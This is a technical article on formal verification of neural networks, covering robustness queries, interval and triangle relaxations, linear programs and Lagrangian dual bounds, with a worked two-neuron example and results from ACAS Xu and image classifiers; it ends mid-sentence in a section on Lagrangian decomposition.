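# Neural network verification by dual relaxations and its use in stress testing

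## The question put to a verifier and its three possible answers

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody has tried. A verifier is a program that takes the network, the set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet. It looks for either a proof that the condition holds throughout the set or an input that breaks it. Many verifiers work with a convex relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the real network can do and some things it cannot. They use duality, a tool of mathematical optimisation, to bound the worst case. People who stress test a model by searching for inputs on which it fails can use the same bounds to rule out failures.

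### Networks, scores and adversarial examples

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to each entry of the result, where each entry corresponds to one neuron. The most important activation function here is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant as long as each neuron's value before ReLU stays on the same side of zero, and the slope can change where one of these values crosses zero.

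An image classifier takes pixel values as input, produces one score per class, and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. A classifier that does well on ordinary test images can still fail on an adversarial example, an image that differs slightly from a correctly classified one but receives a different label. Researchers often test classifiers by searching for such images, but a stronger search may find one where a weaker search found none. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) raised this standard objection in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*.

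A proof needs a precise statement, and "this classifier recognises dogs" is not precise. Bollig (2026) remarks in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that if we could write down exactly which pictures show a dog, we would probably not need a neural network. "Small changes to this picture do not change its label" is much easier to write down precisely, which helps to explain why so much of the field's work concerns robustness.

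### The query as an optimisation problem

Write f for the network, S_in for the input set and S_out for the set of acceptable outputs. A query asks whether the following holds:

for every x in S_in, f(x) lies in S_out.

Dvijotham and colleagues describe S_out by linear inequalities of the form c·f(x) + d ≤ 0, where c holds one coefficient per output and d is a constant. Each inequality can go to the verifier as a query of its own. The left-hand side measures the violation. It is negative when the output meets the condition with room to spare and positive when the output breaks it, so the logical question turns into an optimisation problem:

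maximise c·f(x) + d over all x in S_in.

If the maximum is zero or less, the property holds on the whole input set. If it is above zero, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

A robustness query in this form compares the true label i of an image x₀ with one wrong label j. The input set contains every image within a distance ε of x₀, where distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel. The coefficient is 1 for label j, −1 for label i, and zero for every other label, so the violation is the score of j minus the score of i. If the maximum violation is zero or less, no image in the set scores higher for j than for i. A classifier with ten classes needs nine of these queries for a single image.

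The guarantee therefore covers one image, one distance and one wrong label, and does not extend to other images. Early results differed between inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier of the same name and tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks take five measurements of distance, angle and speed and score five steering advisories. The team picked five arbitrary inputs to one network and checked, at several distances, whether the preferred advisory could change. At one input, Reluplex found a counterexample within a distance of 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. At another, it proved robustness out to 0.1, the largest distance tried. That proof took about four hours, compared with six seconds for the proof at 0.01.

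Katz and colleagues also defined a global version of robustness, in which two copies of the network receive any two nearby inputs. This covers all inputs at once, but it doubles the number of ReLUs and gives up the small input set that makes local queries manageable. They could prove it only for small networks.

The same form accommodates properties that have nothing to do with robustness, and a very small network is enough to show how it works. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and let

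y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The property is y ≤ 2.5. In the notation above, c = 1 and d = −2.5, so the verifier has to maximise y − 2.5. We can find the true maximum by hand, because each ReLU is either on or off. With both on, y = 2x₁. With one on, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and with neither on, y = 0. None of these can exceed 2 when the inputs stay between −1 and 1, and the input (1, 0) gives exactly 2. The largest violation is therefore −0.5, so the right answer is yes. If we lower the threshold to 1.5, the output at (1, 0) exceeds it by 0.5, so that input is a counterexample and the answer becomes no.

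### Yes, no and unknown

A verifier returns yes when it has proved the property, no when it has found a counterexample, and unknown when it has managed neither in the time allowed. Katz and colleagues got all three verdicts from the ACAS Xu networks:

- **Yes.** An intruder flying directly ahead and towards the aircraft never leads to the advisory "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks on which they tested it.
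- **No.** After a "weak left" advisory, with the intruder far above or below, one network should have continued with "weak left" or reported no conflict. Reluplex found an input on which it did neither. Simulations had already hinted at the fault, and the team said that retraining would address it.
- **Unknown.** With a large vertical separation, another network should never advise a strong turn. Reluplex ran out of time.

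Anyone can check a "no" by running the network on the counterexample and looking at the output. A "yes" is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs. Unless the verifier also writes out its proof, the user has to trust that it is sound, meaning that it never returns "yes" when the property is false. A verifier may also be complete, meaning that it always returns "yes" or "no" given enough time.

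*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) surveys several families of methods, all sound but only some complete. It also points out that some incomplete methods may report "violated" even though every real output is acceptable. These methods compute a set that contains every output the network can produce, along with some it cannot, and they may report a violation if any part of that set lies outside S_out. A violation reported on this basis counts as unknown here, because a no requires an actual counterexample.

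A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide the question eventually, but not within a given time. Reluplex is complete in exact arithmetic and still timed out, so a complete verifier with a time limit also has three possible answers.

In the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, unknown earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. A guess raises the expected score only if the tool is right more than about 94% of the time, so answering unknown is usually better. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, and if it cannot, the competition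 accepts the answer that the property holds. A tool that wrongly gives that answer can therefore escape the penalty if no competitor finds a counterexample.

### Bounds from below and from above

The optimisation form shows why a failed attack does not prove that the property holds. An attack tries inputs from the set and keeps the one with the largest violation it finds. The true maximum is at least that large, so the attack gives a lower bound on the worst case. If this bound is above zero, the attack has found a counterexample. If it is below zero, an untried input may still violate the property.

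A relaxation allows everything the network can do and more, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true worst case. If this bound is zero or less, the property is proved, but a bound above zero is inconclusive because the violation may exist only in the relaxation.

In the small example, suppose an attack tries the input (0.5, 0.5) and finds y = 1, far below the threshold of 2.5. Even if it also tries (1, 0) and finds y = 2, it cannot show that this is the maximum. A crude upper bound is 4, since x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can each be as large as 2. But y cannot reach 4, because both expressions would have to equal 2 together, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at once. With a lower bound of 2 and an upper bound of 4 on the maximum of y, the answer for y ≤ 2.5 is unknown, although the property is true. To return yes, a verifier has to bring the upper bound down to 2.5 or less.

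Dvijotham and colleagues used both kinds of bound to measure how often image classifiers can fail, meaning the share of test images that have an adversarial example within a given distance. An attack gives a lower bound on that share, because every success is a real failure. Their verifier gives an upper bound, because every image it proves robust can be excluded from the count. They allowed 300 seconds for each combination of image and wrong label. On classifiers with smooth activation functions, the two bounds nearly met for changes of up to two steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness, so the true failure rate in that range is known almost exactly.

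### Why exact answers can be expensive

Computing the maximum itself, rather than bounds on it, is NP-hard for ReLU networks. A method that solved every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also give polynomial-time solutions to a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows such a method.

A short construction in Soltanalian (2026), *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a graph, a set of points with edges between some of them, and try to divide the points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run from one group to the other. This is the Max-Cut problem, and it is NP-hard. Now build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each point, and for each edge between points i and j add the two neurons

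ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The output is the sum over all edges. If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs describe a division into two groups and the output counts the edges between them. Fractional inputs cannot give a larger output, because with the other inputs held fixed, the output is a convex function of xᵢ and reaches its maximum at 0 or 1. The largest output therefore equals the size of the largest cut, and a verifier that could always decide whether the output stays below a threshold would solve Max-Cut.

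The original proof, by Katz and colleagues, instead started from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each, and built small groups of neurons that imitate "or" and "and". *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that the part meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also accepted every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced that part with one that works and filled a gap in the argument that the problem is no harder than NP, so the theorem still holds. They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

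Other restrictions also fail to make verification easy. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it stays NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide, provided they may be deep. Hardness does not always depend on finely tuned weights either. Soltanalian shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, some families of networks remain hard to verify when random noise disturbs every weight and bias. But Sälzer and Lange note that the hardness disappears when the number of ReLUs is bounded, because a verifier can then check every combination of on and off.

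All of these results concern the worst case. Under standard assumptions, they rule out an exact verifier that is fast on every network. They do not show that a network trained for a particular task is hard to verify, and Soltanalian explicitly disclaims that conclusion for typical trained networks.

The ACAS Xu experiments show how much easier verification can be in practice than in the worst case. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so trying every combination of on and off could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. After Reluplex fixed about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds on the rest often determined their states as well. For one property, it proved 41 of the 45 networks safe with about 1.5 million case splits and about 110 hours of computing, and timed out on the other four. The choice of algorithm also mattered, although the same hardness theorem applies to every program tested. On eight simpler queries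 with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and two of the four general-purpose logic solvers solved none. The networks were small, with five inputs each, so these results are not evidence about networks thousands of times larger.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the usual choice between complete verifiers, which split the query into more and more cases and can take exponential time in the worst case, and incomplete verifiers, which solve a relaxation in polynomial time but return "unknown" for some true properties. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time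 relaxation can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network. How close a particular relaxation comes depends on the network and on how the relaxation treats each neuron.

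## Replacing each neuron with a convex region

The crude bound of 4 in the small example came from bounding each hidden neuron separately and adding the results. Interval arithmetic does this for a network of any size, producing a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Convex relaxations use these limits to draw a region around each activation function.

### Interval arithmetic

Suppose we know a lower limit and an upper limit for every value entering a layer, and collect them in the vectors l and u. The layer computes z = Wx + b. An entry of z is largest when every input with a positive weight sits at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight sits at its lower limit. It is smallest when the inputs sit at the opposite ends. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix W with its positive entries set to zero. Then

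upper limit of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

lower limit of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b.

ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so we can then apply the activation function to both limits and pass the results to the next layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses an equivalent form that needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of four. If m is the midpoint of the input intervals and r is half their width, the new midpoint is Wm + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Bounding the whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice.

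In the small example, the hidden neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1. The intervals for z₁ and z₂ have midpoint 0 and half-width 1 + 1 = 2, so both are [−2, 2]. After ReLU, both values lie in [0, 2], which gives the bound of 4 again.

The limits on z₁ and z₂ are as tight as they can be, since z₁ equals 2 at the input (1, 1) and z₂ equals 2 at (1, −1). The error comes from adding the two neurons as if they could vary independently. Intervals allow every pair (z₁, z₂) in a square, but the pairs the network can produce satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. They form a diamond that fills only half of the square and leaves out the corner (2, 2). *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) calls this error the dependency problem.

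The mismatch can be much larger in higher dimensions. If the input set is an n-dimensional ball (every point within some straight-line distance of an example), the corners of the smallest box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a 28-by-28 image, which has 784 dimensions, one per pixel, the factor is 28. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, identify this mismatch as a reason why interval-based methods struggle with such input sets.

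*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) points out that depth makes the problem worse because each layer starts from the box the previous layer produced. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) gives the example of a small network whose two inputs lie in [1, 3] and [2, 4]. Plain intervals put the output in [−5, 7]. Writing each neuron's value as a linear expression in the inputs, so that repeated terms can cancel, narrows this to [−1, 3].

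Gowal and colleagues avoid some of the loss of precision at the last layer by subtracting the scores before bounding them. A robustness query concerns the difference between two scores, which both depend on the same hidden neurons. Suppose the scores are 3a and 2a, where a lies between 0 and 1. Bounding them separately allows a difference of 3 − 0 = 3, but subtracting first leaves a, which is at most 1. This works for any network that ends in a linear layer, because the output condition is also linear and can be merged with that layer. It doesn't help with the hidden layers, where an activation function separates each linear step from the next.

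### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Intervals bound a neuron's output but don't record how it depends on the neuron's input. A convex relaxation keeps some of that dependence. Suppose a ReLU has input z in [l, u] and output a. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and a = z. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and a = 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and a relaxation can represent it exactly because a is linear in z.

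An unstable neuron has l below zero and u above it. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). This bent line is not convex, because the straight line between two of its points can leave the graph. The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Each side gives one inequality:

- a ≥ 0, from the flat part of the graph;
- a ≥ z, from the rising part;
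- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), from the line that joins the two ends.

The line in the last inequality is zero at z = l and rises to u at z = u, so its slope is u/(u − l).

The triangle is the smallest convex region for this neuron if all we know is that z lies in [l, u]. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, stress that this holds only for a single activation function. The best convex region for a whole network can be smaller than the one we get by combining the triangles, and constraints that cover several neurons at once can remove some of the excess.

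For limits l and u, the triangle has a base of length −l and a height of u, so its area is −lu/2. The error in a is largest at z = 0, where the real neuron outputs 0 and the triangle allows anything up to −lu/(u − l). For the interval [−2, 2], the area is 2 and the largest error is 1. Doubling the width to [−4, 4] raises the area to 8 and the largest error to 2. Loose limits can also make a stable neuron look unstable. A neuron whose input always stays between 0.1 and 1 needs no relaxation, but if the verifier can only establish that the input lies in [−1, 2], it has to use a triangle of area 1.

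These limits are the intermediate bounds, and errors in them accumulate. A larger triangle in an early layer lets more values through into the next layer, which widens its intervals and enlarges the triangles built on them. Salman and colleagues warn that this can be a particular problem in very deep networks. Larger input sets also widen the intervals and make more neurons unstable. According to Chiu and colleagues, this is why such relaxations usually become less effective as the allowed distance ε grows, even when a verifier adds techniques to tighten them.

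### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so a neuron that uses them is never exactly linear over an interval, but a verifier can enclose the curve between two straight lines. Over an interval where z is positive, tanh bends downwards, so a tangent lies above the curve and the chord between the interval's endpoints lies below it. Where z is negative, the chord lies above and a tangent lies below.

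An interval that contains zero needs a mixture of the two. The upper line starts on the curve at z = l and is tangent to it at a point on the positive side. Past that point, the curve bends away below the line. If the interval ends before the tangent point, the chord is the upper line. The lower line is built the same way, starting at z = u and touching the curve on the negative side. This also works for sigmoid, whose curvature changes sign at zero too.

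The tightest convex region for tanh is somewhat smaller than the region between these lines. Salman and colleagues describe its boundary as two line segments joined to parts of the tanh curve. A finite list of linear inequalities cannot reproduce a curved edge, so using only lines makes the problem simpler but loses some precision.

### Ehlers's linear program

A linear program maximises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers can find its true maximum in polynomial time. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, built one for an entire network and used it to guide a verifier that searches through cases. For a ReLU network, the program has variables for the inputs and for the values z and a of each hidden neuron. It maximises the violation c·f(x) + d, with f(x) written in terms of the last hidden layer, subject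 to these constraints:

- the input x lies in the input set, which linear inequalities must describe;
- in each layer, z equals the weights times the previous layer's values, plus the biases;
- a = z for every neuron that is always on, and a = 0 for every neuron that is always off;
- the three triangle inequalities hold for every unstable neuron.

The maximum of this program is an upper bound on the real violation because every run of the network on an input in the set satisfies the program's constraints. The values of z and a from such a run satisfy the equations because the network computes them that way, and they satisfy the triangle inequalities because each triangle contains the whole graph of its ReLU. This requires correct intermediate bounds. If those bounds were too narrow, the program could exclude a real run and the verifier could wrongly return yes.

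In the small example, both hidden neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper side of each triangle is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two inequalities gives

y = a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x₂ cancels because it enters z₁ with a plus sign and z₂ with a minus sign. Interval arithmetic could not use this cancellation, but the triangles can, which lowers the bound on y from 4 to 3. This bound is still too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5, although the property is true.

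For instance, the program reaches 3 at the input (1, 0), with z₁ = z₂ = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1.5. A real ReLU that receives 1 returns 1, so the network outputs 2 there. The input is valid, but no run of the network produces these hidden values. Running the network on the input that the solver returns takes very little compute and sometimes produces a counterexample, but here the property holds at (1, 0) and the verdict stays unknown.

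The relaxation gap in this example is 3 − 2 = 1. Tighter intermediate bounds cannot close it, because [−2, 2] is already exact for both neurons. Looser bounds of [−4, 4] would widen it, because each upper side becomes a ≤ z/2 + 2 and the program's maximum rises to 5, above the 4 that interval arithmetic gives with the exact bounds.

A smaller input set can remove the gap. Let x₁ range from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5. Both z₁ and z₂ then lie in [0, 1.5], so both neurons are always on and the program contains no triangles. Its upper bound on y = 2x₁ is 2, which is exact. Interval arithmetic gives 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 on the same set, because it still bounds the two neurons separately, even though they share the same inputs.

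### The cost of solving it

The numbers of variables and constraints in a single linear program of this kind grow in proportion to the number of neurons, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the program as relatively easy to solve in practice. The intermediate bounds are the main difficulty. Interval arithmetic computes them quickly, but *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that linear relaxations built on such bounds lead to large overestimates. To tighten the bounds, Ehlers minimised and maximised the value of every neuron within the relaxed problem. This requires two linear programs for every neuron instead of one for the whole network, and the programs for later layers are larger because they include all the earlier layers.

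Salman and colleagues measured how much the extra computation helps by searching, on ten images of handwritten digits, for the largest distance at which each method could prove robustness. For an ordinarily trained network with nine hidden layers of 100 neurons, a fast approximate method averaged 0.0114, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Solving only the final linear program exactly raised this to 0.0119, a gain no larger than the precision of their search. Using linear programs for all the intermediate bounds as well raised it to 0.0142, about 25% above the fast method. The corresponding gain for a network with two hidden layers of the same width was about 12%. Ten images are a small sample, but the larger gain in the deeper network is consistent with errors accumulating with depth.

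Salman and colleagues estimated that a network with 10,000 neurons requires solving roughly 10,000 linear programs per image. At about 10 seconds each, ten images would take around 11 days on one processor. Their experiments ran about 100 million jobs and used more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. By contrast, Chiu and colleagues write that methods which pass linear bounds through the layers, without calling a general solver, scale to networks with millions of neurons.

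Stopping a linear program solver early may not give a valid bound. A solver that works through feasible points approaches the maximum from below, so its best value so far may be smaller than the network's true worst case. A solver for the dual approaches the same maximum from above, so a verifier can stop it at any point and still have a valid bound.

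## Bounding the worst case with the Lagrangian dual

Ehlers's linear program requires each layer's values to fit the previous layer's exactly. The Lagrangian dual drops this requirement and instead multiplies each mismatch by a weight and adds it to the objective. Because equations no longer tie the layers together, the problem splits into pieces small enough to solve with a formula, and any choice of weights gives a valid upper bound on the worst case. Dvijotham and colleagues built their verifier on this dual.

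### Pricing the equations between layers

Number the hidden layers from 1 to n and write a₀ for the input x. Layer k computes

zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ and then aₖ = h(zₖ),

where h is the activation function. With the output layer merged into the output condition, as before, the violation is c·h(zₙ) + d. We also need intermediate bounds lₖ ≤ zₖ ≤ uₖ, for example from interval arithmetic. They give limits on aₖ as well.

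Now let all the zₖ and aₖ vary within their limits, whether or not they fit together, and add the mismatches to the objective:

L = c·h(zₙ) + d + Σ μₖ·(Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ − zₖ) + Σ λₖ·(h(zₖ) − aₖ).

The sum with μ covers every hidden layer, and the sum with λ covers all but the last. Each μₖ and λₖ is a vector of multipliers, one per neuron, which may be positive or negative. (Dvijotham and colleagues write both brackets with the opposite sign, which only flips the signs of the multipliers.) Let g(μ, λ) be the largest value of L.

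Whatever the multipliers, g(μ, λ) is an upper bound on the true worst case. The proof takes two lines:

1. Pick any input in S_in and give every zₖ and aₖ the value that the network computes. Every bracket is then zero, so L equals the real violation at that input.
2. These values lie within the limits, so the maximum of L is at least as large.

This inequality is known as weak duality. Like the linear program, it needs correct intermediate bounds.

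### Solving the pieces

No term of L multiplies a variable from one layer by a variable from another. We can therefore collect the terms that belong to each layer and maximise them separately:

- zₖ contributes λₖ·h(zₖ) − μₖ·zₖ, with λₙ = c for the last hidden layer;
- aₖ contributes (Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁ − λₖ)·aₖ;
- the input contributes (W₁ᵀμ₁)·x;
- the constants d and μₖ·bₖ do not depend on any variable.

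The term for aₖ is linear, so it is largest when each entry is at its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and at its lower limit if the coefficient is negative. The term for zₖ splits into one problem per neuron, each with a single unknown z between l and u. For ReLU, λ·ReLU(z) − μz is a straight line on each side of zero. Its maximum is therefore at l, 0 or u, so the verifier computes −μl, 0 and (λ − μ)u and keeps the largest. If the neuron is stable, the two endpoints are enough.

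For smooth activation functions, the maximum lies either at an endpoint or where the derivative is zero. For tanh, the derivative of λ·tanh(z) − μz is zero where tanh(z) = ±√(1 − μ/λ), which has solutions only if μ/λ is between 0 and 1. For the sigmoid σ, the condition is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = μ/λ, a quadratic equation in σ(z). The verifier evaluates the expression at the endpoints and at any solutions between them, so it doesn't need to bound the curve with straight lines. When an activation function has no such formula, Dvijotham and colleagues divide the interval into short pieces and bound the expression on each one, with more pieces giving a tighter bound.

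To compute the input term, the verifier only needs to maximise a linear function over S_in. If S_in consists of all images that differ from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel, the maximum is (W₁ᵀμ₁)·x₀ plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of W₁ᵀμ₁. S_in need not be convex. For example, if an attacker may change at most k pixels, the verifier calculates how much changing each pixel could increase the function and adds the k largest amounts.

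The verifier still has to find multipliers that make g small. For fixed values of the variables, L is linear in μ and λ, so g is a maximum of linear functions. It is therefore convex, and every local minimum is a global minimum. The gradient of g, or a subgradient where g has a kink, is the list of mismatches at the values that maximise L. A subgradient step subtracts a small multiple of these mismatches from the multipliers, and the verifier then solves the pieces again.

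### The small example with one multiplier

The small network has one hidden layer, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, so there is no λ to choose. Give both neurons the same multiplier μ. This loses nothing, because changing the sign of x₂ swaps the two neurons and, since g is convex, averaging two different multipliers cannot make the best bound worse. Then

L = ReLU(z₁) − μz₁ + ReLU(z₂) − μz₂ + 2μx₁.

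Each neuron's input lies between −2 and 2, so its largest contribution is the largest of 2μ, 0 and 2 − 2μ. The input contributes at most 2|μ|. The bound on y is therefore

2·max(2μ, 0, 2 − 2μ) + 2|μ|.

At μ = 0, mismatches carry no penalty and the bound is 4, the same as from interval arithmetic. The bound falls as 4 − 2μ until μ = ½, then rises as 6μ, reaching 6 at μ = 1. The best possible bound is therefore 3, at μ = ½, which leaves the same relaxation gap of 1 as the linear program.

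Subgradient steps find this minimum without the formula. At μ = 0, solving the pieces separately gives z₁ = z₂ = 2, which add up to 4. Even with x₁ = 1, the real values of z₁ and z₂ add up to only 2x₁ = 2. The mismatch is 2 − 4 = −2, so a step size of 0.1 raises μ to 0.2 and lowers the bound to 3.6. Another step gives μ = 0.4 and a bound of 3.2. A third overshoots to μ = 0.6 and raises the bound back to 3.6. Because single steps can make the bound worse, a verifier keeps the best value so far and usually shrinks its steps over time.

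Without the intermediate bounds on z₁ and z₂, L could grow without end for every μ, and the dual would give no bound. Dvijotham and colleagues suggest using the dual to tighten these intermediate bounds too, by making a hidden neuron's value the objective instead of the violation.

### Stopping before the minimum

Weak duality holds for every choice of multipliers, so the bound at each step is valid. If the property were y ≤ 3.5, the verifier could return yes at μ = 0.4 without reaching the minimum at ½. No number of steps would verify the original property, y ≤ 2.5, because the dual bound never falls below 3.

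*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) gives this as one reason why Salman and colleagues recommend solving the dual. The other reason is that the multipliers can take any real value, so the optimisation has no constraints to satisfy.

The verifier must solve the inner problems correctly when it computes its final bound. If it missed the maximum of L, the bound would be too small, and the verifier could certify a property that does not hold. During the search, rough answers are acceptable because they only affect the direction of the next step.

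### Why the dual agrees with the linear program

Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the best dual bound equals the best bound from a linear program that relaxes each ReLU to a triangle, even though the dual is derived using the exact ReLU.

For fixed multipliers, each neuron's term in g is the maximum of a linear expression, λa − μz, over the points (z, a) on the graph of ReLU. Maximising over the whole triangle gives the same value, because a linear expression reaches its maximum at a corner, and all three corners, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), are on the graph. So g is also a dual of the linear program, and its best bound equals the program's maximum, as it does for linear programs in general.

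In the small example, the linear program reached 3 with z = 1 and a = 1.5 in both neurons, which no ReLU can produce. At μ = ½, the dual's inner problem has two optimal solutions, (z, a) = (2, 2) and (−2, 0), both of which a ReLU can produce. Averaging them with weights ¾ and ¼ gives (1, 1.5), the same point the linear program used.

The argument extends beyond ReLU, because the maximum of a linear expression over any set equals its maximum over the smallest convex region containing that set. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual of the original problem gives the same bound as the tightest convex relaxation that treats each nonlinear layer separately. Their result covers sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and some forms of max pooling. For tanh, the dual bound is therefore as tight as the bound from the region with curved edges.

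### Image experiments from 2018

Because the method does not tighten the bounds for ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues focused their image experiments on tanh and sigmoid networks. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared their verified bounds on the failure rate with the results of an attack.

They also compared the dual with a semidefinite method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, which relaxes the products of neurons' values instead of each neuron alone. That method applied only to networks with a single hidden layer. Even there, it produced an informative bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons. The dual's bounds were much closer to the attack's results.

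On networks trained with adversarial examples, the dual gave what Dvijotham and colleagues believed were the first informative bounds for CIFAR-10, although they described the quality of that classifier as "rather poor". For larger changes, around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, other groups had stronger guarantees on MNIST. Those groups had trained their networks to make the verified bound tight, whereas Dvijotham and colleagues took the networks as they were, so the comparison reflects differences in training as much as in verification.

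### Cases with a guaranteed answer

A dual bound is not generally guaranteed to be close to the true worst case. Dvijotham and colleagues prove two guarantees of closeness for a narrow class of problems. The network must have one hidden layer, a smooth activation function (which rules out ReLU) and a linear output, and the input set must be a Euclidean ball of radius ε.

Write F(x) for the violation at input x and G for the length of its gradient at the centre x₀. Let M limit how quickly the gradient changes, so that moving the input by a distance t changes the gradient by at most Mt. If ε is smaller than G/(2M), the repeated step

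x ← x₀ + ε·∇F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖

converges to the true worst case. Each step multiplies the guaranteed limit on the remaining error by εM/(G − εM), which is less than 1 exactly when ε is below G/(2M). For F(x) = tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) around the origin, G is about 1.41 and M about 0.77, so the guarantee covers balls with a radius up to about 0.92.

The step is an ordinary gradient attack, which moves as far as allowed in the direction that increases the violation fastest. Within this radius, the search finds the true maximum to within a known error, so failing to find a violation can count as proof that there is none, which is not true of gradient attacks in general.

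The other result also covers larger balls. It replaces F with a quadratic approximation around x₀. Semidefinite programming can maximise this quadratic over the ball efficiently and exactly, even if it is not concave. If the activation function's third derivative is bounded, the answer differs from the true maximum by at most κε³, where κ depends on the weights and on that derivative. Adding κε³ to the answer therefore gives a sound upper bound whose maximum looseness is known in advance. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind both results are too strong for most practical situations.

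### A dual written as a backward network

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, start from the linear program and derive its dual. They price the same equations between layers, along with the sides of each triangle, and then use the dual's own constraints to eliminate most of the multipliers. In the notation above, they set

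λₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁,

so the contribution of aₖ disappears. For each neuron, μ then follows from λ. It is zero if the neuron is always off and equal to λ if it is always on. If the neuron is unstable and λ is positive, μ is λ·u/(u − l), which uses the slope of the triangle's upper side. If λ is negative, μ is αλ, where α can be any number between 0 and 1.

Computing the multipliers this way looks almost exactly like backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients during training. Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u − l) rather than searching for the best value, so a single pass gives a valid bound. In the small example, λ = 1 for both neurons and u/(u − l) = 2/4, so this choice gives μ = ½ and the optimal bound of 3. In deeper networks, the fixed α is usually not optimal and the bound is looser than the linear program's. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that optimising over α in this form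 is not a convex problem, whereas their own dual is convex.

Faster computation made the bound looser, by an amount that depended heavily on the network. For an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, an attack caused errors on 81.68% of test images, and the bound could not rule out errors on any of the rest. For a classifier trained to minimise the bound, the attack caused errors on 4.11%, and the bound proved that no attack within the same pixel limit could cause errors on more than 5.82%.

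Computing the intermediate bounds was the bottleneck. Wong and Kolter used the same backward network, which required a separate pass for every input dimension and every unstable neuron. They considered this approach "completely infeasible" for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs.

### Pricing disagreement between copies

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma et al., 2020) keeps more of the network together. It makes two copies of each zₖ, one produced by the layer before and one passed on to the activation function. Only the requirement that the copies agree gets a Lagrange multiplier. Each piece contains an activation function, relaxed to its convex region, and the linear layer that follows it. For ReLU, solving a piece still means checking the corners of a triangle.

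This removes λ from the problem. For one hidden layer, Dvijotham and colleagues add two separate maxima:

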